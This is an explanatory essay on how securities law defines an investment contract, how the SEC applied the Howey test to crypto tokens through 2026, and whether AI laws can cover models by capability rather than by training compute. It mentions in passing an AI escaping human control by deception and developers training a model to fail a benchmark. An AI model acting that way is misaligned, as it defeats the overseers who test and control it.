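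An appeals court held that the payphone deals were not investment contracts. It read "profits" to mean a share of earnings or a rise in value, not a fixed payment. It also reasoned that investors with a contractual right to their money were not relying on anyone's efforts. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Edwards* (2004). It held that "profits" meant whatever return investors were seeking, because otherwise a promoter could avoid the law by "picking a rate of return to promise". The Court added that a guaranteed return was especially attractive to older and less experienced investors, who are more vulnerable to fraud.

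The loophole came partly from the Court itself. It had given two examples of profits in *Forman*, then treated them as the complete list in a footnote to a 1990 case. The appeals court relied on language like this, and the Supreme Court had to reject its own footnote. A flexible test can become more rigid in this way when later judges treat examples as requirements.

### Stock and notes

The SEC acknowledged in its 2026 interpretation that there is "no universal test" for a security. Courts apply the Howey test to investment contracts, but use other methods for instruments that the statute names.

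Ordinary stock gets the simplest treatment. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Landreth Timber Co. v. Landreth* (1985), a family had sold all the stock in its lumber business to a Massachusetts tax lawyer, a former client of his and six other investors after a fire damaged the sawmill. Rebuilding cost more than expected, the mill did badly, and the buyers' company sued the family for $2.5 million.

This time the sellers relied on economic substance, arguing that the buyers had taken over an entire business they could run themselves and so were not depending on the efforts of others. Two courts agreed. According to an SEC brief published by the Department of Justice, four federal appeals courts had accepted this argument and four had rejected it.

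The Supreme Court held that when something is called stock and has the usual features of stock, judges need not look further to decide that it is a security. It listed five features: dividends that depend on profits, the ability to transfer the shares, the ability to pledge them for a loan, votes in proportion to shares, and the possibility of a rise in value. The Court reasoned that applying the Howey test to everything would make the rest of the statutory list pointless. People who buy ordinary stock also expect the securities laws to protect them. A rule based on who gained control would raise hard questions about voting rights, vetoes and the number of buyers in every sale of less than 100% of the stock. The parties often could not know whether the law covered them until they had gone to court.

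Justice Stevens, the only dissenter, objected that the family could have sold the mill, the land and the equipment instead of the stock. The buyers would have ended up with the same business but no claim under federal securities law. The choice between selling stock and selling assets usually depends on things like tax, which have nothing to do with protecting investors. Stevens was willing to accept some uncertainty to avoid that result. His example shows a drawback of a simple rule for stock, which is that the parties to a private sale can choose whether the law applies by choosing the form of the deal.

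Notes, which are written promises to repay money, are harder to classify. Companies sell them to investors, but people also sign them when they buy a car or take out a mortgage. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Reves v. Ernst & Young* (1990), a farmers' cooperative in Arkansas and Oklahoma had sold notes that holders could cash in at any time. It advertised them as a safe "Investment Program." When it went bankrupt in 1984, more than 1,600 people held a total of $10 million in notes, and some of them sued the cooperative's auditor. An appeals court applied the Howey test and found that the notes were not securities.

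The SEC urged the Supreme Court to treat a note as a security unless it resembled the kinds that people do not use for investment, and the Court took much the same approach. It presumes that a note is a security unless the note strongly resembles one on a list of exceptions that judges have built up. The list, which courts can add to, includes notes for consumer purchases, home mortgages and bank loans that pay for a firm's current operations.

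Judges use four factors to decide whether a note is a security. The first is why the parties made the deal. The cooperative wanted money for its general business and the buyers wanted interest, as is typical of an investment. The second is how widely the seller distributed the notes. The cooperative had offered them to the general public. The third is what the public would reasonably have believed it was buying, and the advertisements called the notes investments. Finally, judges consider whether something else, such as collateral, insurance or another set of regulations, reduces the risk enough to make securities law unnecessary, and the cooperative's notes had none of these protections.

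The auditor also argued that the notes fell under the 1934 Act's exclusion for notes that mature within nine months, because holders could demand payment immediately. The Court declined to apply the exclusion because holders might also wait years to demand payment. Four justices disagreed on this point, although all nine agreed on how to classify notes.

### Where the courts split

In the 1990s, promoters began selling shares in the life insurance policies of people who were dying, many of them from AIDS. The patient got cash at once, and the investors got the insurance money when the patient died. The sooner the patient died, the more the investors made. The promoter did its most important work before anyone invested, by choosing the policies, estimating how long each patient would live and negotiating the price. Afterwards there was little to do except pay the premiums and wait for the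 patient to die.

In *SEC v. Life Partners* (1996), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that interests in terminally ill patients' life insurance policies were not securities. It reasoned that profits depended mainly on when the patient died, that the promoter's work after the sale was clerical, and that its work before the sale could not by itself satisfy the test for a security. During the case, Life Partners had reduced its role after the sale, changing its product in response to the law.

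In *SEC v. Mutual Benefits* (2005), the Eleventh Circuit refused to distinguish between a promoter's efforts before and after the sale. More than 29,000 people had invested over $1 billion with Mutual Benefits, and the court thought they depended heavily on its skill in choosing policies and estimating life expectancy. This seems the better reading of *Howey*, since an investor who cannot check a medical estimate needs disclosure whether the promoter made it before or after the sale. But the D.C. Circuit's concern was also reasonable, because if skill in choosing an asset were always enough, an art dealer who recommended a painting as an investment might be selling a security. The U.S. Supreme Court has never resolved the conflict. Many states have since added investments in life insurance policies to their own definitions of a security, and in 2015 the Supreme Court of Texas held that Life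 Partners had been selling securities under Texas law.

The courts have also disagreed for decades about what makes an enterprise "common". Suppose a trader manages accounts for 100 customers, never mixes their money and charges each a flat fee. The Sixth and Seventh Circuits would find no common enterprise, because they require investors to pool their money and share the results. The Fifth and Eleventh Circuits would find one, because they require only that the customers depend on the trader's skill. The Ninth Circuit accepts either pooling or a link between the seller's fortunes and the investors'. The flat fee would not create that link, but a fee of 20% of the profits probably would.

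*Howey* does little to settle what counts as a common enterprise, because its facts fit more than one definition. The company pooled the fruit, but it also counted each plot's crop at picking time and kept separate accounts. For years the SEC maintained that an investment contract did not need a common enterprise. It gave up that position in a footnote to its 2026 interpretation, citing court decisions that treated the requirement as essential, but it did not choose a definition.

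Some states use a different economic test. In a 1961 case about a country club that sold memberships to pay for its own construction, the California Supreme Court asked whether buyers were risking their money in the venture. It held that the memberships were securities, although *Forman* would probably exclude them from the federal definition because the members wanted to use the club. WilmerHale also describes a franchise deal that a federal court in Oregon found to be a security under state law but not under federal law. Courts that look past the label can therefore still disagree, because some look for risk and others for expected profit.

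### What relabelling achieved

Sellers have rarely avoided securities law by changing a product's name. Courts have treated deeds to orange groves, leases on payphones and a cooperative's notes as securities, but not the Co-op City shares, even though they were called "stock". Changes to the deal itself have worked better. Life Partners won its federal case after reducing what it did for investors, and the owners of a private company can still sell its assets instead of its stock.

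The evidence on predictability is less favourable. The table shows how the courts ruled in the five main cases on whether the thing sold was a security.

| Case | What buyers got | Trial court | Appeals court | Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Howey* (1946) | Grove plots with service contracts | No | No | Yes |
| *Forman* (1975) | Shares tied to an apartment | No | Yes | No |
| *Landreth* (1985) | All the stock in a lumber business | No | No | Yes |
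| *Reves* (1990) | Notes repayable on demand | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Edwards* (2004) | Payphones leased back at a fixed return | Yes | No | Yes |

The Supreme Court overturned the appeals court every time. These reversals exaggerate how uncertain the law is, because the Court chooses disputed cases and overturns most of the decisions it reviews. Ordinary shares on the New York Stock Exchange are clearly securities. Doubt arises mainly with new products, which the catch-all exists to cover, and it can last for years. The SEC sued over the payphone investments in September 2000, and the Supreme Court did not establish that a fixed return could count as profit until January 2004.

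The SEC, which enforces the law, has not always been a reliable guide either. In 1973 it published guidance suggesting that housing like Co-op City fell outside the Acts, but then it supported the residents in *Forman*. The Court noted the contradiction and gave the agency's view no special weight. Sellers bear most of the risk of guessing wrong, since *Howey* held that an honest mistake about the law does not excuse a failure to register.

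## What happened when the Howey test met crypto?

Crypto assets, usually called tokens, are units of digital value that people hold and trade on a blockchain, a database that many computers maintain together with no single owner. A competent programmer can create a billion tokens in an afternoon and decide what they do, if anything. From about 2016, start-ups began to fund new software by selling its tokens to the public before the software existed, in sales known as initial coin offerings. A buyer might want to use the token once the software was built, hope to resell it at a profit, or both.

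Neither of the securities Acts names tokens, so most tokens could be covered only by the catch-all term "investment contract". The SEC had to apply the Howey test for that term (money invested in a common enterprise, with profits expected from the efforts of others) to a product that nobody had in mind in 1946. It did so for nine years before proposing any rules written for tokens.

### A fund without managers

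In July 2017 the SEC published a report on The DAO, an investment fund that its creators meant to run without managers. A German company, Slock.it, had written the software. In the spring of 2016 buyers sent the fund about 12 million ether, a cryptocurrency, then worth about $150 million. They received DAO tokens, which let them vote on which projects to fund and share in any profits. A hacker took about a third of the ether before the fund had backed any projects.

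Most of the test was easy to apply. Ether counted as money because courts had long accepted payment in things other than cash, and the buyers plainly hoped for profits. The harder question was whether those profits would come from the efforts of others, since the holders themselves chose the projects. The SEC found that their votes gave them little control, because Slock.it had picked the "curators" who decided which proposals went to a vote, and thousands of holders who did not know one another's names could hardly act together.

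The definition therefore covered a new kind of product without a new statute, and with little disruption, because the SEC took no action against The DAO's creators and used the report as a warning. But this was an easy case, because The DAO was an investment fund in all but legal form, while most later tokens came with some promised use.

Five months later, the SEC considered a token whose use was only promised. Munchee, a California company with a restaurant review app, wanted to raise $15 million by selling tokens that diners would eventually spend on meals. The SEC contacted Munchee on the second day of the sale, and the company stopped selling and returned the money. Securities law doesn't cover things people buy to use, as in the Co-op City case. But nobody could yet buy a meal with Munchee's tokens, and the company had told buyers that its work would make the tokens more valuable.

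### The 2019 framework

In June 2018 William Hinman, a senior SEC official, suggested in a speech that bitcoin and ether were outside securities law. The theory, as the law firm Davis Polk summarises it, is that once a network is sufficiently decentralised, nobody in particular does the essential work, so buyers aren't relying on anyone's efforts and there is nobody who could make the required disclosures.

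SEC staff expanded the idea into a *Framework for "Investment Contract" Analysis of Digital Assets* in April 2019. Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, complained that it turned a short test into 38 considerations, many with several parts, and that people without a background in securities law would not know how to interpret it. The day the framework came out, the staff told TurnKey Jet that they would not recommend enforcement action over its tokens, which customers could spend on private flights. That answer was clear but not very useful to others, because few sellers wanted to issue a token that nobody could profit from.

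The staff had good reason to look for decentralisation, since it directly affects whether anyone's efforts matter. But they did not say how decentralised a network had to be. This gave issuers (the companies that create and sell tokens) a reason to spread tokens and votes widely while a small team still did most of the work.

### Telegram's two-stage sale

The messaging company Telegram tried to avoid registering its token as a security by separating the sale from the delivery. In early 2018 it raised $1.7 billion from 175 wealthy buyers and investment firms, promising them 2.9 billion tokens, called Grams, once it had finished building its own blockchain. For this initial sale, Telegram relied on an exemption in American law that lets companies sell unregistered securities to wealthy investors. It argued that the Grams would be an ordinary currency by the time it delivered them, so the buyers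 could resell them to anyone.

The SEC sued in October 2019, a few weeks before the planned launch. In *SEC v. Telegram* (2020), Judge Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan treated the two stages as one scheme. The first buyers had paid much less than the price Telegram expected at launch and stood to gain by reselling to the public. The public would then hold tokens whose value still depended on Telegram, without having received the disclosures that registration requires. Castel barred the delivery. Telegram gave up two months later and agreed to return more than $1.2 billion and pay an $18.5 million penalty.

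The functional test worked as intended here. Each stage looked lawful alone, and a definition that considered only the token would probably have missed the scheme. Castel stated that the security was the whole set of promises and expectations around the Gram, and that the Gram itself was little more than a string of code. But the test had a serious drawback for Telegram, which the SEC had not accused of fraud. The company learned that its structure failed only after two years of work.

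### Two judges in one court

Ripple, a payments company in San Francisco, had been selling a token called XRP for years when the SEC sued it in December 2020. Analisa Torres, a federal judge in Manhattan, ruled in *SEC v. Ripple* in July 2023 and grouped the sales by how they were made.

Ripple had sold about $729 million of XRP directly to hedge funds and other institutions under written contracts. Torres held that these sales were investment contracts, because the buyers knew their money went to Ripple and had good reason to think Ripple would use it to raise the value of XRP. Ripple had sold another $758 million on crypto exchanges, where software matches buyers and sellers anonymously. Torres held that these sales were not investment contracts, because buyers could not tell whether their money went to Ripple or to a stranger, and Ripple's sales had been under 1% of XRP trading since 2017.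 Many of these buyers surely hoped for a profit, but she was not persuaded that they expected it to come from Ripple's efforts. Ripple had also given $609 million of XRP to employees and outside developers, which did not meet the test because the recipients had paid nothing.

The ruling gave the law's protection to hedge funds, which can usually look after themselves, and withheld it from the public.

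Eighteen days later Judge Jed Rakoff, of the same court, rejected Torres's distinction in *SEC v. Terraform*. Terraform Labs had issued UST, a stablecoin, meaning a token designed to keep a steady value, in this case one dollar. A companion token, LUNA, was supposed to hold it there. Both collapsed in May 2022, and holders lost around $40 billion. Terraform asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because many people had bought its tokens on exchanges.

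Rakoff replied that *Howey* does not distinguish between kinds of buyer. The test depends on whether a reasonable person would take the company's words and actions as a promise of profits from its work. Terraform had promoted its tokens to everybody, partly by offering nearly 20% interest on UST deposits, so it didn't matter whether someone bought them from Terraform or from a stranger. He later ruled that the tokens had been sold as securities, and a jury found Terraform liable for fraud in April 2024.

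The rulings differed partly because the cases did. Rakoff was deciding whether the SEC's allegations, if true, were enough, while Torres had the full evidence in front of her, and Terraform had advertised to the public more aggressively. But the two judges also read the test differently, and a seller could not follow both readings. Rakoff's seems closer to the original test, since the 1946 Court judged what the Howey company offered, not what each buyer accepted. Torres was right that it is odd to find an investment contract between two strangers who have promised each other nothing. This problem never arises for ordinary shares, because the statute lists stock as a security.

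### Guenther's charge that the SEC dropped an element

David Guenther, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues in *Cryptocurrencies, NFTs, and the Expanding Definition of “Investment Contract”* (2025) that the Howey test reached so many tokens because the SEC had quietly stopped requiring a common enterprise. He finds almost no discussion of that element in the DAO Report or the Munchee order, and a footnote to the 2019 framework denied that it was a distinct element.

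In *Revak v. SEC Realty Corp.* (1994), the federal appeals court that covers New York held that investors must share in a common pool, usually with a proportional split of the profits. It rejected the looser idea that reliance on the promoter is enough, because that would make the second part of the test repeat the third. Guenther points out that the SEC agreed in a 2001 brief but withdrew that position in 2004. Judges in Manhattan also loosened the requirement. In a 2019 suit by buyers of a token called ATBCoin, the court found a common pool without formal profit sharing, because the value of every coin depended on the success of one blockchain. Later rulings, including the one in the Telegram case, built on that decision.

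Guenther concludes that the SEC has already "torpedoed" the test and that what remains could cover fundraising by almost any business, but this goes too far for large token sales. Telegram put $1.7 billion into building a single network, and every Gram was identical, so the holders would have gained or lost together. This resembles the pooled oranges in *Howey*, even without a formula for sharing profits. In *Ripple*, Judge Torres found a common enterprise for the institutional buyers and rejected the SEC's claim about the exchange sales on a different element, so common enterprise did not decide the disputed point.

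His charge fits the cases on non-fungible tokens (NFTs) better. These are unique tokens, often linked to a picture or video clip. In August 2023 the SEC acted against Impact Theory, a media company that had sold about $30 million of them while telling buyers it was trying to build the next Disney. Peirce and another commissioner, Mark Uyeda, dissented, noting that companies that sell watches, paintings or collectibles also talk up their brands, and the SEC does not treat their customers as investors.

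The SEC's 2026 interpretation again requires a common enterprise, but this does not fully answer Guenther because private buyers can sue too. The ATBCoin case and a case over video clips of basketball highlights were both private suits. Buyers' lawyers can still cite the looser rulings, though those come from trial courts and don't bind other judges.

### "Regulation by enforcement"

The most common complaint about these years was that companies learned the law by being sued. The SEC received the first request for rules on digital assets in March 2017, four months before the DAO Report, and at least six more by July 2022. Peirce and Uyeda made this complaint inside the agency. Peirce calculated in 2023 that the SEC, at its current pace, would need about 400 years to work through all the tokens it thought were securities. She noted that a rule would cover all of them on the day it took effect.

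Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC from 2021 to January 2025, replied that rules already existed and that most sellers were ignoring them. His reply has some merit. The SEC had told sellers how it saw them in its 2017 DAO Report, and some of the people it sued were frauds. Agencies also sue only a few offenders and expect the others to take notice.

That works only if everyone else can tell whether their case is similar, and after July 2023 two federal judges disagreed on that question. Registering was also harder than Gensler made it sound. The SEC now accepts in its *Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026) that its existing rules often require disclosures that do not matter to token buyers and omit others that do. Some exemptions from registration restrict resale or sales to the general public, which hinders a network that becomes useful only when many people hold its token. The agency adds that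 some issuers may respond by going abroad, leaving American buyers with fewer choices or weaker protection.

In January 2025 a federal appeals court ordered the SEC to better explain why it had refused to write rules that Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, had requested in 2022.

### The reversal

That same month, after President Trump returned to office, the two dissenters took over crypto policy. Uyeda became acting chairman and set up a Crypto Task Force led by Peirce.

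The SEC had sued Coinbase in 2023 for running an unregistered exchange. On 7 January the trial judge allowed an early appeal, which could have settled the disagreement between Torres and Rakoff. The SEC dropped the case for good on 27 February and later dropped similar cases against the exchanges Kraken and Binance, leaving the disagreement unresolved.

The SEC could not undo all of its past enforcement. Torres had ordered Ripple to pay $125 million for its sales to institutions. In 2025 Ripple and the SEC jointly asked her to cut this to $50 million and lift her order against further violations. She refused, because two parties cannot agree to set aside a court's judgment that one of them broke federal law. Both sides dropped their appeals that August, more than four and a half years after the SEC sued.

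In the GENIUS Act of July 2025, Congress excluded dollar stablecoins from the definition of a security if the company issuing them has a licence under the Act. That test depends on who issues the token and what it is for, so nobody has to apply *Howey*.

### Five classes of token

On 17 March 2026 the SEC published an interpretation of the law for crypto assets. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates trading in derivatives such as futures on oil and wheat, joined the interpretation and agreed to apply its own statute consistently with it. The interpretation replaces the 2019 framework and sorts tokens into five classes by their characteristics, uses and functions.

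| Class | What it is | Example | Is it a security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital commodity | A token that people need in order to use a working network, and whose value comes from that network and from supply and demand | Bitcoin, ether, XRP | No |
| Digital collectible | Art, game items, meme coins and the like | CryptoPunks | No |
| Digital tool | A ticket, membership or credential | Ethereum Name Service domain names | No |
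| Stablecoin | A token designed to keep a steady value | Dollar stablecoins | Some are |
| Digital security | A share, bond or other listed instrument in token form | A company's stock on a blockchain | Yes |

Under Gensler, the SEC had maintained that the vast majority of tokens were securities. The interpretation classifies most of them as non-securities, under the same statute and test. The SEC also concedes that some tokens may fit no class or more than one.

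Classifying a token as a non-security does not settle whether securities law applies to its sale, because the token can still be the subject of an investment contract, as the orange groves were in Howey. For example, the SEC's list of digital commodities includes LBRY Credits, but in 2022 the agency won a case against the company behind them for selling them as unregistered securities. The company closed after losing. The SEC's two positions are compatible because one concerns the token and the other concerns how the company sold it.

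### How a token enters and leaves the law

In the SEC's reading, a token becomes subject to an investment contract when its issuer persuades people to invest by promising essential managerial work from which they could reasonably expect to profit. The promise has to come from the issuer or someone acting for it, so the enthusiasm of unconnected fans does not count. It also has to reach buyers before or during the sale, so a later promise does not turn an earlier sale into a securities sale.

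The level of detail also matters, because a plan with milestones, a timetable, staff and funding probably creates a reasonable expectation of profit, while a vague promise probably does not. This is a fair reading of *Howey*, since someone who buys on a vague promise is mostly betting on the price. But it rewards the wrong sellers. A developer who explains carefully what the money is for takes on the duties of a securities issuer, while one who says next to nothing may owe buyers no disclosure.

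The contract then stays attached to the token through each resale until the two separate. They can separate because the issuer has done what it promised, or because buyers can no longer reasonably expect it to. Either a public announcement that the issuer has abandoned the project or a long silence is enough. The issuer remains liable for fraud and for failing to register the original sale.

The SEC uses the issuer's own words to judge whether the issuer has kept a promise. An issuer that promised to "decentralise" its network has kept that promise once the network meets the issuer's description of decentralisation, whatever other people mean by the word. Founders no longer have to guess how much decentralisation is enough. They can set themselves a standard that is easy to meet, though a low one may put off buyers.

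Davis Polk doubts that people trading tokens can apply these rules. To know whether a token is currently subject to securities law, they would have to collect every promise the issuer and its agents made, decide which ones concerned essential work, and determine whether each of those has been kept or abandoned. The issuers of about 10,000 existing tokens made their promises before anyone knew the rules. The firm also asks whether the SEC has given up the idea, common in Gensler's time, that a token can embody a security. If an invisible contract comes with every sale, an exchange that handles the token may need to register whether or not the token itself embodies a security.

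### Giving tokens away

The Howey test requires all of its elements, so a seller can escape the definition by removing one. Telegram had tried to do this with timing, and The DAO's creators with votes. Others tried to remove the investment of money through airdrops, in which an issuer gives tokens away. The issuer gains a large group of holders who have a reason to use and promote its network.

In 2018 the SEC considered the case of Tomahawk Exploration, an oil company that had offered "free" tokens to people who promoted it online, and treated the promotion as payment. The SEC's 2026 interpretation keeps that principle but distinguishes between what people do before and after an airdrop is announced. If an issuer announces an airdrop and then requires people to do something to receive it, the SEC's assurance does not apply. If the issuer rewards people for what they did before the announcement,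 they have not invested money, even if they were paying customers.

An issuer may also say that an airdrop is possible, as long as it gives no terms or conditions. So people can spend money on a service because they hope for free tokens, and the issuer can encourage that hope without making a sale. Strictly speaking, this follows from the test, since the recipients have risked nothing on the tokens. But many will sell them for money, and whether securities law protects the buyers again depends on what the issuer has promised.

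### Regulation Crypto Assets

The SEC proposed rules for tokens, called Regulation Crypto Assets, on 18 August 2026. An issuer could use a "startup exemption" once, to raise up to $5 million over four years. A "fundraising exemption" would allow up to $75 million a year. Issuers using either would have to describe their project to buyers and would remain liable for fraud. Only the fundraising exemption would require financial statements and regular reports. It has two tiers, and *SEC Proposes Tailored Exemptions for Cryptoasset Offerings* (Dudek, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit for the lower one at $20 million a year. State registration rules would no longer apply to these offerings.

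The proposal also includes a safe harbor, a set of conditions that guarantees a legal result to anyone who meets them. An issuer could end its investment contract by certifying on a form that it has finished the work it promised or has permanently stopped. This would spare traders much of the investigation that worries Davis Polk. But because issuers would certify their own exit, buyers would depend on the SEC to challenge false certificates. Steptoe's *SEC Proposes Regulation Crypto Assets* aptly calls the result "lifecycle regulation". Most financial products stay inside or outside securities law permanently, as the SEC notes, while a token can enter and leave.

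The proposal does not define "investment contract", so, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains, the Howey test still determines who needs an exemption. The exemptions, however, use a technical definition and cover only contracts about a crypto asset, meaning a digital representation of value on a "cryptographically-secured distributed ledger". If two start-ups sold the same promise of profits to the same people, one with tokens on a blockchain and the other with entries in an ordinary database, only the first could use the new exemptions. The advantage is modest because other exemptions for small offerings exist, but it gives companies a reason to use a blockchain they do not otherwise need.

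Comments closed on 20 October. According to EconoTimes' *Ripple Urges SEC to Finalize Crypto Proposal With Trading Clarifications* (2026), Ripple wanted the SEC to adopt the proposed rules, while the consumer group Public Citizen wanted it to withdraw them because the exemptions could weaken protection for ordinary investors.

### The CLARITY Act fails in the Senate

Courts don't have to follow an interpretation, and a later commission can replace it, so the crypto industry wanted a statute. The Digital Asset Market Clarity (CLARITY) Act ran to more than 600 pages and would have divided oversight of crypto between the SEC and the much smaller CFTC, with the CFTC getting the larger share. A version passed the House of Representatives in 2025, but the bill failed a procedural vote in the Senate on 15 September 2026 after Democrats opposed it. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered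 a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reports that opponents thought the industry was trying to write lenient rules into law.

The SEC's own rules may not last long either. On 25 November Elizabeth Warren and other Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee published a letter asking the agency to withdraw Regulation Crypto Assets, saying it "only serves to help crypto assets escape" regulation. *Senate Banking Democrats Urge SEC Chair Atkins to Withdraw Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026), an article on the finance site HedgeCo.Net, adds that the Democrats had just won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. They cannot order the SEC to drop a proposal, but from January they will control its budget and its oversight hearings.

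### Was the definition to blame?

The definition did have faults. Courts had never agreed on what a common enterprise was. No one had needed to know whether an investment contract passes to the next buyer or when it ends, because few people resold a row of orange trees, whereas crypto tokens are resold constantly. Crypto made both gaps a serious problem, and the SEC probably could not have closed them for certain without a Supreme Court ruling or a new statute.

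Much of what people call the failure of the Howey test in crypto was a failure to write suitable rules for the products the test covered. Since 1996 the SEC has had a general power to exempt securities from the registration rules. In 2018, when Peirce and others were already asking for clarity, it could have written something like the 2026 exemptions without changing the definition.

Party politics only partly explains the swings in policy. NPR observes that crypto regulation can change with control of the White House, but the DAO Report, the 2019 framework and the suits against Telegram and Ripple all came under Jay Clayton, whom President Trump had appointed. The change in 2025 was still much larger than the one between Clayton and Gensler. A broad standard made that change easy, since the SEC could exclude most tokens from securities law by interpreting the same words differently.

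A precise number would not necessarily have been safer from a change of administration. President Biden's executive order set an exact compute threshold of 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Because the term "investment contract" is in a statute, private buyers could still sue if the SEC declined to enforce it, and Judge Torres could still order Ripple to pay a penalty.

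## Can a law cover AI by what it is capable of?

The Howey test has lasted because it depends on what a deal offers its buyers, however the seller arranges it. A capability test would similarly cover every AI model that has a given ability, whatever its size, design or price.

A capability test does not weaken as training becomes more efficient. If a developer matches an older dangerous model with a fraction of the compute, a compute threshold may miss the newer model, but a capability test would cover both. It would also cover a distilled copy without anyone having to work out how much compute the original took, and it would exclude a huge model with no dangerous capabilities.

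*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* accepts this advantage but points out that ability is much harder to measure than compute.

Some capability tests go out of date because they compare a model with its rivals. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, describes frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Under that wording, a model that can help with chemical weapons would no longer be covered once better models appear, even though it is just as dangerous. A test that names a fixed ability keeps the model covered, but the number of covered models grows as the ability becomes common.

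### Biden's definition in words

President Biden's 2023 executive order, which set the 10^26 threshold, also defined the models it was meant for by their abilities. Besides meeting technical conditions such as the parameter count, a "dual-use foundation model" had to perform well at tasks that pose "a serious risk" to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks; and escaping human control by deception.

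A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop people from using these abilities. It also met the definition if someone could "easily" modify it to have them. Both provisions make sense, because users can get around safeguards and anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it. But the order set no limit on how much money or skill an "easy" modification could take, which matters a great deal for a model that thousands of programmers can download.

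For as long as the order lasted, the interim compute threshold, rather than this definition, determined who had to report to the government. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP could therefore fit the definition exactly without its developer having to report it.

### How California's bill reversed direction

California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) came closer to writing a capability test into law. The version the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered a model trained with fewer if its developer "could reasonably" expect it to perform as well on commonly used benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024.

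The second clause was meant to keep the bill from going out of date. Because the comparison year was fixed, the law would have covered cheaper and cheaper models as methods improved, and eventually small start-ups. Opponents argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the State Assembly amended it repeatedly.

The yardstick was also hard to apply, because a developer would have had to compare its model with a 2024 model that apparently nobody had released. The best models at the time had used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP or less. Epoch AI estimated that two public models had exceeded 10^26 FLOP by June 2025, and both came out in 2025. Experts could have projected the 2024 model's scores from past trends, but a company and a prosecutor would probably have hired different experts, who could have reached different estimates.

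The final text dropped the clause about performance. To be covered, a model now had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. This changed nothing in the short term, because a run of that size already cost more than $100 million. Over time, falling prices would have taken models out of the law's scope, while the May version would have covered more models as methods improved. The table applies both versions to three invented models. It assumes that computing prices keep falling at the rate Epoch AI measured and that California leaves the compute threshold at 10^26.

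| Model | May 2024 version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in 2026 with 4 × 10^26 FLOP, for about $230 million | Covered | Covered |
| Trained in 2026 with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, as good as a 10^26 model from 2024 | Covered | Not covered |
| Trained in 2028 with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, for about $50 million | Covered | Not covered |

From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million floor. On the same price trend, $100 million would buy about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 2027. The agency could therefore have narrowed the law by raising the threshold, but lowering it to 10^25 to catch efficient models would not have widened the law, because the floor would still have excluded them.

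Both versions would have ended up covering the wrong models. The May version's error, covering too much, was probably easier to correct, because companies that a law covers needlessly have a strong reason to complain to legislators, while hardly anyone has a reason to complain about a law that covers too little until something goes wrong.

### A secret test of hacking ability

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave a group of agencies 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process" that measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order contains no compute threshold or revenue test. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic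 spying and code-breaking, decides which models qualify after consulting White House officials and the agency that defends civilian networks.

A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and may help choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any licensing requirement. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn clients of the law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners. They also advise developers to consider which staff will need security clearances.

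If the benchmark is secret, developers cannot train a model on the questions or train it to fail them, and attackers cannot learn from them. But a developer also cannot run the test itself and has to ask the government to run it.

The order's test covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify, although it would have fit Biden's definition.

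### What the public has learned since August

The administration finished the voluntary framework around 1 August and has not published it. Most of what the public knows comes from unnamed people who attended White House meetings on 4 August or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they said a covered model is closed-source, meaning that outsiders cannot download it, has state-of-the-art capabilities, and poses national security risks. Neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" was clearly defined. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) gives the same account from a person familiar with the briefing, who may have been one of Axios' sources.

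In September another Axios *Scoop* (2026) quoted a source who said the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The White House had not let people scan or photograph the final document, so the companies were working largely from memory.

Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September to get the text (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The administration then reached an agreement with the group, but it still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of the 60 pages it withheld, which include a seven-page document called "Voluntary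 AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.

If the reports are right, the framework's definition differs considerably from the test in the order. "State-of-the-art" compares a model with its rivals, so a model that could break into a bank's network this year might no longer qualify next year. "National security risk" could extend beyond hacking. The definition also excludes open models, which anyone can download, regardless of what they can do.

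The exclusion of open models is the hardest part to justify, because two models with identical hacking skills would get different treatment if one developer published its model and the other sold access. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) argues that the exclusion will become harder to defend as open models catch up, since a model is still risky when people can download it. In the administration's defence, many strong open models come from Chinese companies that would not volunteer them for an American review. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist, Joseph Hoefer, who thinks the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. But this does not justify letting an American company skip the review before it publishes an open model,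 which is the last point at which a review could do much good.

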